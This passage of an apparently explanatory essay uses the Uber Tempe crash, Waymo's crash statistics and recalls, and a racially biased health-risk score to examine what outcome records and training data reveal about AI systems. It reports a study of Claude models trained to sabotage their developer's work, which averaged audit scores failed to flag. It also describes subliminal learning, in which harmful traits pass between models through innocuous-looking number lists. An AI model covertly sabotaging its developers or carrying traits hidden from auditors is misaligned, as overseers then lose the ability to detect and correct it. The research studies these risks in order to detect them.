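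The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking as hard as possible about two seconds before the impact. This estimate is more cautious than the formula's, apparently because the investigators counted back from the impact the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. A car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed, so a car that started braking then would have stopped with room to spare.

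The same arithmetic applies to Moir's remark. A driver who saw only what the video shows would have had 125 feet to react and stop. The hardest braking the road allowed would have taken about 73 feet, leaving her less than a second to react. Moir's conclusion was therefore reasonable for a driver who saw as poorly as the camera, but wrong for one with normal eyesight. The video was also no basis for judging a machine whose radar had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before she appeared in the picture.

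### The operator and the company

Despite the software's errors, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

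The NTSB also found that failings at Uber contributed to the crash. The NTSB expected a system still in development to make mistakes, so it concentrated on the safeguards around the software. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

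Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

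The NTSB does not assign blame, and only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Walker Smith told Wamsley that the company's conduct was still open to criticism. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

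*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary on the case, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It was harder to expect her to stay attentive over dozens of uneventful trips, and the NTSB regards humans as very poor at this kind of monitoring.

### What investigators needed besides the video

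Uber gave the investigators data covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered, but they still needed the company to explain its design rules. The log shows that the predicted path changed to "stationary" 2.6 seconds before the impact, but only someone who knows how the software handled relabelled objects can tell why. Uber had also designed the software to go a full second without emergency braking, which would look like a failure to react to someone who had only the log.

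The investigators' account changed as they learned more. NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, issued in May 2018, stated that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. It also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. By the final report, the investigators had established that the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² after a one-second delay if this would prevent a crash, and that it did sound an alert, although far too late. An engineer who read only the preliminary report might add emergency braking to a car that already had it and leave the delay in place.

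The investigators could check some of Uber's data against other records. Uber's log of the car's movements matched the data from the Volvo's built-in recorders. Vasquez said she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Streaming records showed that a programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip.

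The NTSB relied on Uber for the labels, the predicted paths and the reasons for suppressing braking, because no independent record of them existed. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division was also a member of the investigation's automation group. Uber said that it had provided complete access, and tampering is less likely because the log was so damaging to the company. Investigators cannot count on this kind of cooperation. In a later case over a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Tesla's control of the evidence became part of the dispute.

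Uber also replayed sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This suggests better software could have prevented the crash. But Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version contained other changes too, the result does not show which change caused the earlier braking. Engineers would have to rerun the original version, changing one rule at a time, to find out.

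### The same crash with an end-to-end model

Investigators could trace the failure through Uber's system because the system was modular and its log recorded readable intermediate results. The labels showed a fault in perception, and the predicted paths showed another in prediction. Braking was suppressed because of how Uber had designed the planning stage. Uber could then change each of these parts. But the log does not show why the software mistook a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle.

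If the car had used an end-to-end model, investigators could still establish from the raw radar and lidar data that Herzberg was detectable 5.6 seconds before the impact. The recorded commands would still show that the car did not brake for her, and the braking calculations would be the same. But the log would contain no sequence of labels, no prediction that she would stay still and no plan to pass her on the right. It would show a one-second delay only if the maker had added the delay as a separate rule outside the model.

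An end-to-end model might have avoided this crash. Uber's software lost track of Herzberg's movement because of a hand-written rule about what to keep when a label changed, and a model without labels has no such rule. But it could fail for other reasons, and investigators would have to find them by replaying edited recordings, as in the warehouse example, perhaps with the bicycle removed. Outsiders can run such tests on a robot model like OpenVLA, whose weights are public, but for a commercial car they would need the maker's help. Even if the tests showed that the bicycle mattered, the maker, unlike Uber, would have no specific rule to correct and would probably have to retrain the model and test it again.

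## Waymo's crash record: what counting outcomes can show

In Tempe, investigators had a detailed log of a single crash. People judging Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, have hundreds of crash reports and a mileage total, but almost no access to the software. They can still learn a good deal from these records. Luck tends to even out over hundreds of millions of miles, so outcome bias is a smaller worry than when judging one decision. A crash count also reflects faults that no examiner would have thought to test for. Counting crashes also holds the software to the same standard as human drivers, who are licensed without any inspection of how their brains make decisions.

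### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
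| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An injury crash counts no matter who caused it or who got hurt. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which someone hit its car while it was legally parked, because police statistics leave out such vehicles too. Anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation.

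Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-recorded crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because its own rate is also per vehicle. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so using crashes per mile for the comparison would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police, and gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.

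The correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with the correction. The airbag figures, which include no such correction, also show a reduction of 82%.

Chance adds some uncertainty. Crashes that happen independently at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical random variation is the square root of the expected count. For 183 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is about 157 to 211, or 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For the three serious crashes, the interval is 85% to 99% fewer. These intervals leave out uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo says it can't easily put an interval around the estimate of unreported crashes.

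Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the figures were 169 and 88.

### A count by the insurers' institute

Waymo has an interest in the results of its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They collected 1,692 reports that operators of driverless cars filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not crashes.

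The researchers then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

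This method replaces Waymo's estimate of unreported crashes with the researchers' own judgement about which crashes people report. Both methods could be inaccurate, but they are unlikely to be inaccurate for the same reason. Teoh and colleagues also found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo car 13 times, while the Waymo car hit the other vehicle twice.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, or about 1.9 with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the institute's rates within about 2% of Waymo's. The San Francisco gap probably arises because Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets where its taxis work, while the institute averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach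 seems fairer to a taxi company. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 crashes expected of human drivers, so with the institute's lower rate there, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71%.

Both analyses also depend on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can tell how often their cars crash per mile.

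Critics also object that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison but add that doing better than the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models.

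Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so they have no occupants who could be injured. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit. But it notes that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with local human crash rates, which addresses much of this concern, but only for the roads in the comparison. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo says its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway benchmark.

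### Ruling out deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and a record with none is weaker evidence of a low death rate than one might expect. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). If a given rate would make that probability lower than 5%, a record with no fatal crashes is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* miles without a fatal crash is about 3/*n*.

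Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. The 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 3/50, or 0.06 per million miles. Human drivers on comparable roads were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million, so Waymo's result is consistent with a rate nearly three times the human one. To bring the upper bound down to the human rate, the cars would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

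*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, made this calculation before any such service existed. It used the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. (Its rate is lower partly because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of the vehicles involved.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

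They found that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. They concluded that companies cannot prove their cars are safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. Waymo would need far fewer miles to show a larger difference, such as the cars preventing four deaths in five.

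Waymo does not yet publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so the number should lie between zero and three. The upper bound rises with each:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | Half |
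| 1 | 0.017 | About four fifths |
| 2 | 0.023 | Slightly higher |
| 3 | 0.029 | About 30% higher |

Two fatal crashes would be enough to leave the question open, even if a speeding driver had run into a stationary Waymo both times.

### New software, old miles

All these calculations assume that the same system drove every mile. Waymo regularly changes its software, so the 271.3 million miles come from many versions, some of which no longer run on any car.

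A single version of Waymo's software may do little driving before it is replaced. For example, the fault behind the school-bus recall affected software that the company released on 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November, eleven weeks later. At the pace of spring 2026, the fleet covers about 43 million miles in eleven weeks. If a version drives that far without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 0.07 per million miles, about three times the human rate. That is enough driving to judge injuries, since a fleet with Waymo's average would have about 29 injury crashes and human drivers about 160. But Waymo may have already replaced the version by the time anyone calculates the result.

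Pooling versions can also hide a decline in safety. If one version had doubled the injury rate over its 43 million miles, there would have been about 29 extra crashes, and the headline figure would have dropped only from 82% to 79%.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. It also says that it approves each new release through a separate internal process, using simulations and other tests, and later uses the crash record to check that process. This is a reasonable way to run a fleet, but it means that confidence in a new release has to come mainly from evidence other than crashes, and Waymo holds most of that evidence.

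### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Suppose the count is right, but nobody can explain why the cars crash less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that a lack of explanation need not count against a system. He is writing about diagnostic software, but his argument also applies to robots. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though how it works is still uncertain. Doctors can justify these prescriptions with evidence that patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't.

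London also thinks medicine has good reason to distrust explanations, because plausible theories of how the body works have often supported useless or harmful treatments. For example, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two drugs that were expected to save lives by suppressing irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign after a heart attack. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so someone who had asked only for a convincing mechanism would have kept prescribing them.

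Waymo's evidence is weaker than a drug trial's in some ways. A trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so that the groups are otherwise similar. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo's cars and human drivers, and the adjustments for location are an attempt to make up for this. Waymo's driving software, unlike a pill's composition, can also change after the data are collected.

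Other philosophers doubt that reliability is all a doctor needs. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), argue that a doctor who cannot understand an AI system's recommendation cannot help the patient weigh it. The objection is at least as strong for robots, since a pedestrian never agreed to take part. Theunissen and Browning, in *Putting Explainable AI in Context* (2022), argue that a doctor cannot tell from a system's high average accuracy whether to rely on it in a particular case. They want the institutions behind the system to explain why people should trust it in a given setting and to disclose the assumptions built into it, but they don't ask for an explanation of every decision.

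London can accept much of this, because he wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which someone has tested it. Under that restriction, Waymo's record justifies driving on city streets like those where it has already driven, but provides no evidence about freeways. A good average also doesn't show what happened in a particular case. A trial can show that aspirin does more good than harm, but a doctor investigating one patient's internal bleeding still has to find out whether aspirin caused it.

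### School buses and closed lanes

Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, one of the company's cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo discovered this by monitoring its fleet.

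Videos from Austin showed other Waymo cars passing stopped buses. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) reports more than 19 incidents there and no injuries. School leaders asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo had already changed its software in November, and it announced a recall in December. But Austin school officials counted at least five more illegal passes after the software change, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

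On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane. Waymo suspended freeway rides, changed the software in June and later resumed the rides.

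It happened again on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how footage of this spread online before California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that it had barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", but it stopped driverless freeway rides in other states as well.

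| | School buses | Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | More than 19 in Austin | 13 in Phoenix and the Bay Area | 11 between 1 October and 9 November |
| Vehicles in the recall | 3,067 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Remedy | Software update in November 2025 | Software update from 16 June 2026 | No freeway driving; no final fix by 30 November |
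| After the remedy | At least five more incidents in Austin | The 11 autumn incidents | |

Rivers (2026) gives the autumn figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are weak reassurance, especially with construction workers behind the cones. If each entry has a probability *p* of a collision, the probability of eleven entries without one is (1 − *p*)¹¹, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 24%. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in almost one entry out of four.

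None of this contradicts the 82% figure. The freeway incidents happened on roads that the comparison excludes, and even on city streets, the miles driven by a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child are counted as safe. Anyone tracking only injury crashes would have learned of the fault only when a car hit someone. People found these incidents by looking at the cars' behaviour: Waymo through its monitoring, officials through reports from the road, and other drivers with their phones.

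The recalls made some information public. Under American law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify NHTSA, describe the defect and the events that led to its discovery, and provide a remedy. In most recalls, owners take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can install new software itself, often before it files the notice, so its recalls serve more to disclose defects than to repair them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, states that every affected car had already received an interim fix. The same was true of the second recall in November 2026, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

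The explanations in the notices are brief. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the June filing, in which Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. Investigators could tell the two apart using the Tempe log, but here outsiders have only Waymo's summary. They could not judge from it whether the June update would work, and had to wait until October and November to find out. Before California lets the cars back, Waymo now has to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

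Averages can hide bad behaviour in language models too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts and scored them for signs of misconduct. The average scores clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who did not know which versions were which, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and identified all three. The scores for individual transcripts had nearly always reflected the sabotage, but the averages hid it because even the two harmless versions often behaved erratically.

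## Training data that explained a fault, and data that hid one

A crash count can show that a fleet has a fault but not where the fault came from. If the cars learned their behaviour from examples, the fault may have come from those examples, which is the main argument for making companies disclose them. The clearest tests of this argument come from outside robotics. American hospitals used a health-risk score that underestimated how ill Black patients were, and researchers traced the error to what the program had learned to predict. In later experiments, language models picked up preferences from lists of numbers in which a reader would have found nothing wrong.

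### A health score that predicted bills

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helps hospitals and insurers choose patients for special care schemes. These schemes give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the people who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such programs to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

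The program uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. It asked the doctors of other patients in the top 45% to consider enrolling them.

The researchers compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. A White patient could therefore get a place ahead of a Black patient who was considerably sicker.

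The cause was the label, the answer the program learned to give for each patient in its training data. The score was supposed to identify people with complex health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the maker used each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Costs rise with illness, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

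Suppose each condition leads to an invented $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A program that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, since both cost $8,000. Training it on more patients would not close the one-condition gap, because its spending predictions are already correct.

Anyone who checked the real score against later costs would have found it accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The bias appeared only when the researchers counted illnesses instead of dollars. Even with a large sample, judging a system only by its outcomes can miss such a bias, because someone has to choose which outcome to count. Here the maker had chosen cost for both training and checking.

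Outcomes in training data can also mislead in other ways. Omar, in *Unabashed Bias* (2021), retells the case of a program that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma in the records did die from pneumonia less often, because they went to hospital sooner and doctors, who considered them high-risk, treated them faster.

### One change of label

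Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the program. They saw the claims that went into it, the scores that came out, what the maker had trained it to predict, and what later happened to the patients. But they did not have the maker's national training data and, as Omar points out, they could not see how the program turned raw claims into the variables it used to calculate the score.

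This meant they couldn't retrain the maker's program with a different label. Instead, they trained three models of their own that differed only in their labels, using two thirds of the hospital's data and keeping the rest for testing.

| Label | Share of all costs in the model's top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
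| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the training label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would qualify automatically. Nothing else about the training changed, so the label must account for the difference.

The study also estimates a much larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, by a different method. The researchers took the maker's original scores and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. To do this, they used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which a program would not have known in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

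After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients from its national data. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the maker then kept the same data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

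The company publicly defended its product. Omar quotes its statement that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that health systems and doctors could address any gaps. But he also quotes a marketing brochure that promoted the score as a way to find people who needed help before their health became catastrophic. Two New York State departments wrote to the company about the bias on the day the study came out.

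Doctors did little to correct it. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9%.

The cost label was not secret. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had compared the ten most widely used programs and judged them all by how well they predicted cost. So publishing the label would not have been enough to expose the bias. Someone also had to ask whether cost reflected illness equally well for every patient, and needed medical records to find out.

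### The case for keeping everything

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the health study's researchers, also co-wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which makes a general case for this kind of access. He and his colleagues accept that nobody can work out what a program will do just by reading its code, but they argue that outsiders can still examine how people built it.

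"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes two programs that the word "algorithm" covers. The "screener" gives each job applicant, borrower or patient a score, and the "trainer" produces the screener from past cases. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer: which past cases to include, which facts about each person to make available, and what to predict. The screener then follows more or less mechanically from these choices. For example, a police force that trains a screener to predict arrests will hire different officers from one that trains it to predict good relations with residents.

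Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to store all these components, including the training data, and make them available for examination and experiment. An examiner could then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. She could also run the training again. If she gets much better predictions from the same data and label, the company may have hidden something in its version or trained it carelessly. She could also give the trainer invented data for which she knows the right answer. None of this is possible with a human manager, who may not know why he preferred one applicant to another.

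The argument works best for the systems it was meant for, which make the same kind of decision many times and stay unchanged long enough to inspect. The maker of a robot's neural network would also have to store the training settings and starting weights, since these affect what the network learns from the same examples.

Some faults also leave no trace in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and so hires women only if they interview badly. If interview performance predicts performance at work, the women in the company's records will do worse than men with similar applications, and a program trained on those records will rate women lower. The dataset does not include interview results, so an examiner could read every row without discovering why the women did worse.

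Privacy is a serious objection to opening such records. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' data, so they released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the real data's statistical patterns. Other researchers can use it to follow the analysis, but it is less useful for discovering new faults, because it may not preserve a pattern that nobody knew was important. Someone still has to work with the real records under the supervision of the organization that holds them, as these researchers did with the hospital.

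Kleinberg and colleagues call companies' concern for their trade secrets understandable but not laudable. At a minimum, they want companies to keep the records so that the parties to a lawsuit can obtain them, which is much less than asking companies to publish them. The health score suggests that companies could disclose some useful facts with little commercial harm. The maker could have stated the score's label in one sentence, and its competitors were already using the same label.

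The remaining objection is the cost of keeping records. Search engines and advertising systems retrain constantly on new data, and their owners may not keep enough to reconstruct any particular version. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that governments have imposed heavy record-keeping before when the benefits seemed worth it. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, American law required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. A record of a swap takes up far less storage than a day of footage from a robot's cameras, so the comparison probably understates the burden on robot makers. But they already have to store the footage to train on it, so the added cost is in keeping it afterwards.

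### A preference passed on through numbers

Storing the data helps most if an examiner can recognise a problem in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues cast doubt on whether she can. They reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with the trait.

The researchers started with two copies of the same model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers threw out any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They trained the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists. For comparison, they trained a control student on lists from a model with no special preference. Then they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

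A Nature Asia notice about the published study reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher with harmful tendencies also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

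Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with public models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the effect and added actors and politicians to the list of favourites. In the most striking case, a model mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that favoured him.

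The effect was weaker, however, when the teacher wrote chess moves, and it was almost absent in Ministral, one of the three models. Some preferences reversed, so that students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

van der Weijden and colleagues also tested whether a simple statistical classifier could tell the biased teacher's lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Over several thousand lists, a score of 0.53 would be hard to put down to luck, so there may be a faint difference. But no single list would look suspicious to a person reading it.

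In some models, much of the signal seems to lie in how often each number occurs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family. An auditor with control lists could measure such frequencies, but she could not infer from a surplus of some three-digit number that the student would prefer elephants.

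### Why the starting point matters

The original study found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see in a simplified form. Let *δ* be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its preference. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights changes the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jδ*. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this difference, and one ordinary training step of size *η* changes them by

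*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*

Taking the dot product of this step with *δ* shows whether the student is moving in the same direction as the teacher did:

*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. If the student has different starting weights, its *J* is different too, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument applies only to small changes, and we can't tell from it how much of a particular preference the student picks up.

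Tang and colleagues tested how much the two models need to have in common. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 |
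| The order of the original training data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it was usually tiny without one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects.

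Skills can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but stayed far behind the teacher. A student from a different base model got 9.5% right, practically the same as its control at 9.3%.

How the student absorbs a preference is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings. The transfer depends on a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and it mostly disappears if training skips those places. The student also seems to learn a general nudge to its internal signals, similar to the one the instruction produced in the teacher. The forum post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion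 matrices* explains that this is plausible because adopting one nudge is easier than memorising thousands of number lists.

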